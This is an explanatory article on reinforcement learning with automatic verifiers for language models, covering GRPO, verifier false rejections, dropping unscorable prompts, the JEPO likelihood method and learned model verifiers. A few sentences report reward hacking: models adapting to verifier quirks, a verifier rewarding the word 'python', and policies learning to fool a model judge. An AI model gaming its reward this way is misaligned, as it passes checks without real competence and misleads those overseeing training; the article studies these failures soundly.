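# Reinforcement learning for language models when only part of the training data has an automatic verifier

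## How training with a verifier works, and what happens to prompts it cannot score

In reinforcement learning, a language model responds to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades the response, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly graded responses more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grade comes from a program called a verifier. For a math problem, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with the prompt's reference answer, which developers assume is correct. For a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

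Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models after pre-training, introduced the name RLVR in 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made the method popular, although a later stage of its training added learned reward models for general prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models are now trained with RLVR. The reward takes little compute and needs no human grader, and developers widely assumed it would be hard to game.

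All of this assumes that the program can score the prompt. Most prompt collections also include proofs, requests for advice, and problems without recorded answers, which it cannot score. Whether such a prompt helps training, harms it or has no effect depends on the calculations in a single training step.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek. For one prompt it runs like this:

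1. The model writes $G$ complete responses, known as rollouts. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts differ. Groups of 8 or 16 are common, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The verifier gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage $A_i$, a measure of how much better that rollout scored than the others in its group.
4. The algorithm updates the weights, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less probable.

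The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm, compares rewards with the predictions of a second network, which is trained to predict them and is typically about as large as the model. GRPO compares rewards with the group mean instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

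For the update, GRPO first computes a value $L_i$ for each rollout $i$, which is an average over the rollout's $T_i$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$L_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

It then adjusts the weights to maximise the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

$$\operatorname{mean}(L_1,\dots,L_G)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

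Here $t$ is a token's position in the rollout. The model with current weights $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how much one batch can change the model. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a good rollout started with probability 0.01, raising its probability above 0.012 does not increase the objective further. The last term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the model's output differs from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for this difference. Some later systems omit this term.

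*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, a network trained to grade responses. RLVR uses the same formula but replaces that network with a program. In both cases, the advantage depends only on differences in reward among the rollouts in a group. If every rollout for a prompt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, however good or bad the rollouts are.

### Prompts without a usable verifier

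Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable when no "reasonably simple automatic procedure" can check a response against the true answer, though they concede that the boundary is blurry. Splitting the problem by what is missing is useful because the remedies differ.

Sometimes a reference answer exists, but the program cannot match a correct response to it because the two are written differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 12/36 and 1/3, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A programmer can patch cases like these one at a time. Tang and colleagues cite a harder case, where the reference answer is a whole statement: for every real $x$, $x^2+(a-1)x+1 \geq 0$. A correct response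 might state that condition in many ways, and a program would need parsing rules written for that one problem. Proofs are harder still, because the reference answer runs to several paragraphs and another correct proof may share almost nothing with it.

Rejecting a correct answer is called a false negative, or false rejection. Huang and colleagues measured how often three widely used rule-based verifiers make this error, using a strong open reasoning model's responses to problems from four mathematics training sets. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. In general science, the share of correct answers accepted fell below 60%.

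In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two large language models regrade 226,000 mathematics responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected. The two models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, though other papers sometimes quote it as the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. The sample came from four responses to each of roughly 250,000 problems, so by rough arithmetic the verifier rejected about a tenth of the correct answers, which is in line with Huang and colleagues' figure. The most common cause was stray natural language in the answer, followed by formatting and notation.

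Other prompts could be checked automatically but lack a recorded answer. For example, someone may have copied an algebra exercise from a forum without its solution. A program could easily check "x = 7" if the data recorded that the answer is 7. Such a prompt is unlabelled, and labelling it takes money and labour. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the examples of medicine and finance, where only experts can supply the answers and their time is expensive. The common substitute is a pseudo-label, usually the answer that most of the model's own rollouts agree on, which works well unless the majority is wrong.

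Some prompts have no single right answer. If someone asks how to persuade an elderly father to stop driving, two excellent replies might not share a sentence. Neither a better parser nor a paid expert would produce one reference answer for deciding which replies pass. To train on such prompts, developers use lists of criteria or a second language model as judge, and Gupta and Joshi document errors in both.

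### Eight rollouts, three outcomes

Suppose the prompt asks how long a journey takes, the reference answer is "3 hours", and four of the model's eight rollouts are correct. The table gives the advantages in three situations that differ only in what the verifier accepts.

| Situation | Accepted | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
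| All four correct rollouts say "180 minutes"; the verifier accepts only "3 hours" | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| One correct rollout says "3 hours", three say "180 minutes" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| The verifier converts units | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

When the verifier rejects every response, each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the weights. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the formula's denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The computation used to generate the eight long responses is wasted, even though half of them are right.

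If the verifier accepts only one rollout, that rollout gets +2.65, more than two and a half times what a correct rollout gets under the sound verifier. The other seven get −0.38 each, even though three of them are correct, so the update pushes down those three as hard as the four incorrect ones.

Training still moves in the right direction on average. The four correct rollouts have a mean advantage of +0.38 and the four wrong ones −0.38, a gap of 0.76, against a gap of 2 with the sound verifier. Gupta and Joshi give the general rule. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. Before the division by the standard deviation, verifier error scales the learning signal by

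$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

In the example, $\rho^+$ is 0 and $\rho^-$ is 0.75, so $J$ is 0.25. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation raises the signal to 0.38 of its proper strength.

The average doesn't show that the large positive update goes to one particular way of writing the answer. Over many steps the model will learn to write "3 hours" rather than "180 minutes", which is harmless here and even convenient. Gupta and Joshi mention stranger adaptations, such as a model that began answering in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English. For a proof, or for the inequality above, the verifier may not accept any phrasing, and then the model cannot adapt by changing its wording.

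The same prompt can produce both kinds of bad group. Suppose each rollout has an even chance of being correct, and a quarter of the correct ones are in the form the verifier accepts. Each rollout then passes with probability one in eight, and all eight in a group fail with probability $(7/8)^8$, about 34%. With a verifier that scored every rollout correctly, all eight would fail with probability $(1/2)^8$, or 0.4%. This calculation optimistically assumes that rollouts fail independently. Correlated failures make all-zero groups more common, and one audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found verifier failures strongly correlated within groups of eight, though shared difficulty may explain part of that.

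Xu and colleagues counted such groups in a run with eight rollouts per prompt. Early in training, the rule-based verifier accepted no rollouts for 50% of prompts. When language models regraded the same rollouts, 35% of prompts had no correct one. About 15% of the prompts in those batches therefore yielded nothing only because the verifier rejected correct answers. The gap narrowed later, but by the end of the run the verifier had wrongly rejected at least one rollout for 46.7% of the training prompts. These shares are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of data, because the team picked questions with low measured pass rates, and a verifier that rejects correct answers lowers those rates.

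### Dropping the prompts

An all-zero group provides no training signal, so it can be discarded. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this through dynamic sampling. During training, it keeps sampling prompts, discards every group in which all rollouts pass or all fail, and updates the model once the batch is full of mixed groups. Dynamic sampling raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 42 to 50 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. This was the largest gain among the changes the team added one after another, although the order may have affected the result. *DSPO* (2025), a method for training models that search for information, adopted the same filter.

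*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, reports that dynamic sampling with groups of eight held accuracy back after about step 75 and used substantially more compute. The paper's explanation is that the filter removes the correct responses from a group and leaves the poor ones. This is hard to accept, because *DAPO* discards whole groups, but the measurement may still be valid. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) offers a sounder objection. It proves that, on prompts the model solves less than half the time, the filter magnifies the advantages of wrong rollouts more than those of correct ones. The model therefore learns to avoid mistakes it has already made more than it learns to repeat its rare successes.

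*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes how prompts drop out of training when the group size is fixed. Hard prompts usually produce all-zero groups and easy ones all-one groups, so training settles on prompts of middling difficulty. Its remedy is to spend more rollouts on hard prompts. This can help with a problem the model solves one time in fifty, but not with one whose correct answers all fail the verifier's match, since sixty-four rejections carry no more information than eight. When every reward is zero, a developer cannot tell from the rewards alone which kind of problem it is.

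The blunter policy is to remove unscorable prompts before training starts. This can shrink the dataset considerably: Tang and colleagues estimate that an automatic scorer could not handle at least 40% of the roughly 22,000 examples they took from Numina, a collection of mathematics problems. Less obviously, it also skews the remaining data towards mathematics with short answers and code with tests. *DAPO*'s developers went further, selecting and rewriting problems until all 17,000 in their training set had integer answers. Where the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the rewritten problem asked for $a+b+c$. Common benchmarks also favour short answers, so their scores are a poor measure of the harm this skew does.

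Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 questions whose answers rule-based verifiers tend to misjudge, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions in each of three ways. With a rule-based verifier, the model scored 53.0% on the new benchmark after training on questions with easily checked answers, and 58.6% after training on questions whose correct answers the verifier was prone to reject. Training on the second kind of question raised the score to 68.7% when a small language model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected. On MATH, a standard benchmark of competition problems, all three trained models scored between 72.4% and 73.4%.

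The first comparison is only suggestive. The difference between 53.0% and 58.6% is 14 questions, and half of the benchmark comes from the same collection as the training questions of the two better runs, so familiarity with the source may explain some of the difference. With a second base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the runs ranked in the same order on HardVerify-Math, but training on the easily checked questions gave the best result on AMC, another competition set. The ten-point gap between 58.6% and 68.7% is stronger evidence, because those two runs used the same kind of questions and differed in the reward. However, this gap measures how much false rejections lower the score, so it is more direct evidence for repairing the verifier than against dropping data.

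Dropping prompts that the verifier cannot score is defensible because it only wastes training data, whereas scoring them badly can ruin the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python"; accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. In another study they cite, training with judges that were right 81% of the time or less left the model worse than before, and judges had to be right about 92% of the time to help. Replacing a missing verifier with something weaker carries the same risk.

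Training on scorable prompts also improves performance on unscorable ones to some extent. Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with rewards that came only from the scorable part of their data, and its accuracy also rose on the unscorable part of the test set. This is probably the best argument for leaving unscorable prompts out of training. But both parts of the test set came from the same collection of mathematics problems, so the result gives little reason to expect that training on mathematics will improve a model's advice about an elderly father's driving.

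## Competition mathematics in which 40% of the answers defeat the verifier

Tang and colleagues used Numina data, in which every problem has a reference answer, but their verifier could not handle 40% or more of the problems. It relied on Sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics that handles short expressions much better than whole statements. To learn from the problems the verifier could not handle as well, the team developed JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound for policy optimisation), which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025.

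JEPO measures the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after a given piece of reasoning, and rewards reasoning that raises this probability. It never checks the model's own answer. The measurement takes little compute. A program appends the reference answer to the model's reasoning, runs the network once over the text, and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The same procedure works for an integer and for a three-paragraph proof.

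### Reasoning as a hidden variable

A rollout has two parts: a chain of thought $c$, which contains the reasoning steps, and a final answer $a$. Given a prompt $x$, the model writes the chain with probability $\pi_\theta(c|x)$ and then the answer with probability $\pi_\theta(a|x,c)$. JEPO's training data supplies the prompt and the reference answer $a^*$ but no chain, which makes the chain a hidden (or latent) variable. The overall probability of the reference answer is an average over all the chains the model might write:

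$$\pi_\theta(a^*|x)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\pi_\theta(a^*|x,c)\big]$$

Training should raise the logarithm of this quantity. There are far too many possible chains to add up, so a program can only sample a few, and a few samples give a biased estimate of the gradient. Jensen's inequality, which dates from 1906, offers a substitute. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

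$$\log \pi_\theta(a^*|x)\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*|x,c)\big]$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log-probability of the reference answer, and samples give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The two sides are equal if the reference answer has the same probability under every chain. Otherwise, they differ by the KL divergence between the model's distribution over chains and the posterior over chains given the reference answer.

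The standard way to narrow the gap is to train a second distribution over chains, conditioned on the answer, which gives the full "evidence lower bound" of statistics. For a large language model, this second distribution would be another large model. Tang and colleagues prove that their bound is the special case in which the model's own distribution over chains replaces the second one. This bound is looser but doesn't require training a second model.

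### The two parts of the update

For a sampled chain, the gradient of the bound is

$$\log\pi_\theta(a^*|x,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c|x)\;+\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*|x,c)$$

The first term is a reinforcement learning update on the reasoning. Its reward is the log-probability of the reference answer, rather than the pass or fail that RLVR uses. As in GRPO, only differences in reward within a group matter, but here the algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the group's other chains from each chain's reward.

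The second term is ordinary supervised learning on the answer. It makes the reference answer more probable after the chain, whether or not the chain was good. If the model wrote no reasoning, only this term would remain, and JEPO would be the same as supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs.

JEPO is closely related to RLVR. If RLVR gives a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference answer exactly, both methods have the same optimum, a model that always gives that answer. Without the logarithm, the JEPO update would equal the RLVR update averaged over all the answers the model might give after each chain of thought. Tang and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the noise in the gradient and usually reduces it.

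The logarithm changes how much each problem counts. Raising the probability of an answer from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.69 to its logarithm, as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. Problems therefore still contribute when the model hardly ever gives the reference answer.

For long answers, it is almost necessary to use the logarithm of the probability. A 300-token proof whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has an overall probability of about $10^{-90}$, which is useless as a reward, while its logarithm is a manageable −208. For this reason, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls log-probability rewards generally more practical for long references.

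### Four chains, worked through

Averaging over several chains before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. With $G$ chains it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(a^*|x,c_i)\right)\right]$$

With one chain ($G = 1$), this is the bound already derived. It never loosens as $G$ grows, and it converges to the true log-probability as $G \to \infty$. Tang and colleagues used four chains in their main experiments.

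Suppose the model writes four chains for one problem, and the reference answer has probability 0.4 after chain A, 0.2 after chain B, and 0.1 after chains C and D.

| Chain | Probability of reference answer | Logarithm | Advantage, single-sample bound | Advantage, four-sample bound | Share of supervised update, four-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.92 | +1.16 | +0.41 | 50% |
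| B | 0.2 | −1.61 | +0.23 | 0 | 25% |
| C | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.15 | 12.5% |
| D | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.15 | 12.5% |

The single-sample bound is −1.78, the mean of the four logarithms. The four-sample bound is −1.61, the logarithm of the mean probability, 0.2. If the model could write only these four chains, all equally likely, the exact log-probability would be −1.61, and the single-sample bound would be 0.17 too low.

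Under the four-sample bound, a chain's advantage is the logarithm of the mean over all four chains minus the logarithm of the mean over the other three. Removing chain A lowers the mean from 0.2 to 0.133, so A's advantage is +0.41. Removing B leaves the mean at 0.2, so B's advantage is 0. Removing either C or D raises it to 0.233, so each has an advantage of −0.15.

The single-sample bound divides the supervised update equally among the four chains. The four-sample bound divides it in proportion to the probability each chain gives the reference answer, so the model mostly learns to write the answer after reasoning that already makes it likely.

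RLVR with exact matching would get less signal from these four chains. The model would write one answer after each chain, and the probability that none would match the reference is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 39%, in which case every advantage would be zero. JEPO gets the same graded signal from the chains every time.

Before the update, JEPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation and then clips them to between −1 and +1, because log-probabilities vary far more widely than rewards of 0 or 1. In the example, A's advantage becomes 1.77 after the division and +1 after clipping, while C and D get −0.67 each.

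The four-sample formula behaves differently with long reference answers. If four chains give the reference answer log-probabilities of −300, −305, −310 and −315, the first makes it about 148 times as probable as the second does, so the mean probability over all four is almost exactly a quarter of the first chain's value. The advantages are +4.7, −0.28, −0.29 and −0.29. The second chain is far better than the fourth, yet the update pushes both down about equally. For proofs, then, JEPO tends to reward the best of the four chains and treat the rest as equally bad.

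### Settings that mattered

A response must contain the phrase "the final answer is" so that the program can detect where the reasoning ends. A response without it receives a reward of −10 and is excluded from the JEPO loss. Tang and colleagues found that smaller penalties made training less stable, and that a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, helped preserve the format.

The program must also use the log-probability of the whole answer without dividing by its length. Other training methods commonly divide by length, but JEPO did not work well on proofs when it did so.

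The supervised term also has a weighting coefficient. Values between 0 and 0.01 worked well for problems with short answers, while Numina and the proofs needed about 1.

### Choosing a loss for each prompt

JEPO rewards one exact wording of the answer, whereas a good verifier accepts any equivalent expression. To accept them all, JEPO would have to add up the probabilities of every acceptable answer, and usually nobody can list them. Tang and colleagues accept that RLVR has the advantage wherever a good verifier exists.

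They therefore combined the two losses. For each prompt, the model writes four rollouts and the verifier scores them. The algorithm applies the ordinary reinforcement learning loss if at least one rollout passes, and the JEPO loss if none does. Nobody has to sort the problems into verifiable and unverifiable ones beforehand, and a prompt still contributes to training when the verifier rejects all four rollouts.

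The team acknowledges that the rule cannot distinguish unverifiable problems from hard ones. If the model solves a verifiable problem one time in five, all four rollouts fail with probability $0.8^4$, so the rule applies JEPO about 41% of the time. This may well be useful, since the group would otherwise provide no training signal. The supervised term is a risk, though, because the team found that giving it a high weight on short-answer problems led the model to memorise reference answers even after poor reasoning. They nevertheless recommend a high weight for Numina, so hard problems with short answers are likely to get an unsuitable setting. The team doesn't report which prompts received which loss, so the size of this effect is unknown.

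The rule also leaves some verifier errors uncorrected. In the journey problem, a single accepted "3 hours" makes the rule select ordinary reinforcement learning, which still lowers the probability of the three correct rollouts that end in "180 minutes". JEPO helps only when the verifier rejects every correct rollout in a group.

### Results on Numina

The team trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, separately with RLVR, JEPO and the combined rule. They kept a tenth of the problems for testing. The paper's appendix gives 22,000 as the total before this split, which would mean about 2,200 test problems, but the main text gives 22,000 as the size of the training set.

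They scored the test answers in two ways. The first counts only the answers that the verifier accepted as correct. The second also counts an answer that the verifier did not accept if a judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, decides by a majority of five votes that it agrees with the reference. They did not use the judge in training, so none of the three models could have learned to exploit it.

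All three models improved steadily on the full test set when scored by the verifier. RLVR improved slightly faster than JEPO, as expected since it trained on that score, and the combined rule kept pace with RLVR. Adding the judge raised accuracy by about 25%, and under this score JEPO and the combined rule improved faster than RLVR and finished slightly above it on the full test set. Their lead was larger on the unverifiable 40%. The combined rule has the best case overall because it did well under both scores.

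Training with RLVR also improved performance on the unverifiable problems, even though they provided no rewards. This is plausible because much of the algebra is the same whether the answer is an integer or an inequality. Only the gap between the JEPO and RLVR curves on those problems can therefore be attributed to JEPO.

Numina also contains worked solutions, so Tang and colleagues tried the more conventional approach of fine-tuning the model on them directly. Accuracy dropped at first, apparently because the solutions did not follow the step-by-step style the model had learned earlier. It later recovered and rose, but generally stayed below that of the reinforcement learning runs.

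The paper presents the Numina results as curves, without a table of final accuracies, and describes JEPO's final lead only as slight. If the unverifiable part of the test set has about 880 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Testing all the models on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that, but a slight lead could still be due to chance.

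The judge is a bigger concern. It sees only answers that the verifier rejected, so it can raise a score but never lower one, and the paper doesn't compare its verdicts with those of human graders. It might also favour JEPO. The paper reports that JEPO raised the probability the model assigns to the test set's reference answers, while RLVR did not. A verifier accepts many wordings, so RLVR can make correct answers more common without favouring the reference wording. JEPO's answers are therefore probably worded more like the references, and a judge that compares the two may be more likely to accept them, even when they are wrong. Human grading of a few hundred answers from each model would show how accurate the judge is and whether it favours JEPO.

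But wording cannot explain all of JEPO's performance. JEPO came close to RLVR when the verifier scored both, even though JEPO never trained on the verifier's output, and the verifier would normally reject an answer with the right phrasing and the wrong mathematics.

### Short answers and proofs

Tang and colleagues also tested JEPO at the two extremes of verifiability. One was MATH, whose short answers are easy for Sympy to check, so it strongly favors RLVR. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the training set, they trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on 7,500 problems and tested them on 2,500.

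On the training problems, RLVR earned the highest reward for a given distance from the starting model, followed by four-sample JEPO and then single-sample JEPO. On the test problems, four-sample JEPO matched RLVR. The team suspects that RLVR overfitted the training prompts. With the larger model and about the same computation, JEPO moved further from the starting model and reached roughly 70% test accuracy, modestly above RLVR. JEPO's training reward at a given distance also rose as the number of sampled chains increased from one to eight, as the theory of the tighter bound suggests.

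None of the 58,088 proofs from Numina has a short answer to extract, and many are several paragraphs long. Without a verifier there was no RLVR baseline, so JEPO was compared with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the reference proof straight after the problem. For both model sizes, JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and the likelihood also levelled off at a higher value.

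Here, cutting the weight of the supervised term from about 1 to 0.01 made the 70-billion-parameter model progress much more slowly, and removing the term made it level off at a worse likelihood. The team's explanation is that a chain of thought for a short-answer problem already contains the solution, so the answer follows almost automatically, whereas a chain for a proof is more like an outline, and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

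Likelihood is a weak measure of whether a model can prove things. A model can make reference proofs more probable by picking up their notation, stock phrases and layout. A single wrong sign ruins a proof but may affect the probability of only one or two tokens. A model may also be able to prove a theorem by a different route without assigning a high likelihood to the proof in the dataset. The team did not grade any proofs that the models wrote, saying that even frontier models were poor at assessing long proofs. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning first helps the model predict human proofs, but not that it helps the model prove more theorems.

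The comparison with fine-tuning also gives JEPO an advantage, because it equalizes passes through the data rather than computation. Fine-tuning processes each proof once per pass, while JEPO first writes four chains, one token at a time, and then processes the proof after each of them. The extra computation matters less in the comparison with RLVR, because both methods have to generate rollouts. JEPO adds a pass over the reference answer for each chain but needs no verifier.

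### Tests on smaller models

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, retested JEPO on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Like much of the original team, most of them work at Meta. They used MATH and DeepScaleR, another collection of short-answer mathematics problems, and measured accuracy both when the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and when it samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. These are the percentages of correct answers with four chains per prompt, averaged over two runs:

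| Model and test | RLVR, greedy | JEPO, greedy | RLVR, sampled | JEPO, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.1 | 43.2 | 40.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen, MATH | 53.2 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 42.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 26.2 | 28.2 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 37.9 | 37.0 | 31.6 | 27.1 |

The two methods score about the same under greedy decoding. With sampling, JEPO scores lower in every row, by almost eight points in one. This is probably because a log-probability reward heavily penalises a model that gives the reference answer almost no chance, so the model learns to spread some probability over every plausible answer. That spread doesn't affect greedy decoding, but sampling sometimes picks one of the wrong answers.

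This partly conflicts with the original MATH result, since Tang and colleagues sampled their test answers and still found JEPO level with RLVR. They used larger models and a very low supervised weight on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not mention lowering the weight, which may explain some of the difference. The test answers in the Numina experiment were also sampled, so if sampling puts JEPO at a disadvantage, its slight lead there may understate what it learned.

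Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the multi-sample bound isn't worth the trouble, because it did no better than a plain log-probability reward under greedy decoding, and a reward that depends on the whole group is hard to compute efficiently for large groups. In their sampled results, however, JEPO beat the plain reward in all four rows of the table, by 3.5 to 6.2 points. This agrees with the original finding that four-sample JEPO beats the single-sample version.

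The retest was less encouraging on proofs, where JEPO only equalled supervised fine-tuning. Both methods reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better) of 3.04 with Llama, and they reached 2.78 and 2.77 with Qwen. VeriFree, which rewards the probability itself instead of its logarithm, left Llama's perplexity at the starting value of 3.62.

The reasoning chains also shrank, from an average of 474 tokens to 34 for Llama and from 226 to 14 for Qwen, counting the formatting tokens. With so little reasoning left, JEPO amounts to a more complicated form of supervised fine-tuning.

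Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of this collapse to the models before any training, when shorter chains already tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference answer. The reward therefore favoured shorter chains from the first step. Chains shrank on both short-answer problems and proofs, but grew back only on the short-answer problems.

Keeping the chains long did not solve the problem. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty on short chains preserved the reasoning but made the predictions worse. Training the model beforehand to write proofs after its own chains kept the chains at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result only matched fine-tuning. One explanation the team considers is that a long proof gives the network room to reason internally as it writes, so a separate chain adds little.

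None of this refutes the original proof result. Tang and colleagues trained for roughly ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues acknowledge that JEPO might overtake fine-tuning with that much computation. The original paper doesn't report chain lengths for its proof runs, so it is unclear whether the reasoning kept its length or shrank and then grew back. Either way, the benefit for proofs seems to require a lot of computation.

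*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the collapse more directly by changing the reward. The method first scores the reference answer without any reasoning. A chain is then rewarded only to the extent that it improves on this baseline, and gets zero if it does worse. If every chain in a group makes the prediction worse, they all get zero, so the update no longer favours the shortest one.

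The method can also give extra weight to the tokens of the reference answer that are hardest to predict without reasoning. In one version, the weight is the inverse of the token's baseline probability. If reasoning raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.10, this adds 1 to the reward before any scaling, while an increase from 0.95 to 1 adds only about 0.05. A chain of reasoning therefore earns little reward for helping with stock phrases that were already predictable.

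Wang and colleagues trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 general question-and-answer pairs, and report better results and much less collapse than with supervised fine-tuning and earlier methods without verifiers. But the version of JEPO in their comparison rewards the log-probability after each chain separately, which corresponds to the single-sample bound. So the comparison doesn't show how their method would perform against the stronger four-sample version that Tang and colleagues used on Numina.

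## Free-form answers, scored by a second model or by their probability

Exam questions in medicine, economics and chemistry usually have a reference answer, but it is often a phrase or a sentence. If the reference answer is that a drug "slows the heart", then "the heart rate falls" is also correct, but a program that compares the two strings will reject it. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that simple rules could check only 45.4% of a large set of college exam questions, compared with 60.3% of their school mathematics problems.

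A developer can still turn a free-form reference answer into a reward. One way is to have a second language model judge whether the response agrees with the reference. The judge can recognise a paraphrase, but the policy (the model in training) may learn to write responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Another way, which JEPO uses for mathematics, is to measure how probable the policy finds the reference answer after its own reasoning. This needs no second model, but the score depends on how the reference is worded.

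### A second model as the verifier

Su and colleagues' approach assumes that comparing two answers is much easier than answering the question. The open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered only 22.6% of their college questions correctly. But when it had the reference answers, its verdicts on other models' responses agreed closely with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.88.

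Running a 72-billion-parameter judge on every rollout is expensive, and an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter judge gives worse results. On mathematics, the policy reached 62.7% with the large judge and 58.8% with the small one. The team therefore trained a small verifier to imitate the large judge:

1. They took 20,000 questions from the school mathematics set and 20,000 from the college exams, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with reinforcement learning, sampling four responses per question.
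2. The 72-billion-parameter model judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and its verdict served as the reward.
3. They saved all 160,000 responses with their verdicts, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the verdicts.
4. They set those 40,000 questions aside and used the new verifier to train fresh policies on other questions.

This requires no human labels beyond the reference answers. The team collected the policy's responses while it was improving, so the verifier also learned from a realistic mix of good, bad and badly formatted answers.

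The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, then outputs "yes" or "no". A binary reward uses only that word. The soft reward also uses the probability $p$ that the verifier gave it:

$$r=\begin{cases}p(\text{yes}) & \text{if the verifier outputs yes}\\ 1-p(\text{no}) & \text{if it outputs no}\end{cases}$$

The two probabilities add up to almost 1, so in both cases the reward is roughly the probability of "yes". Suppose the verifier outputs "yes" for two responses, with a probability of 0.95 for the first and 0.55 for the second. The binary reward is 1 for both, but the soft reward is higher for the first.

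The table gives the percentage of correct test answers after the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

| Field | Before training | Rule | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| College: science and engineering | 16.3 | 25.3 | 29.0 | 32.7 |
| College: social sciences | 14.9 | 26.6 | 29.1 | 32.8 |
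| College: humanities | 15.2 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 35.6 |
| College: applied sciences | 13.3 | 21.1 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| College: other | 14.8 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| College: all | 15.0 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |

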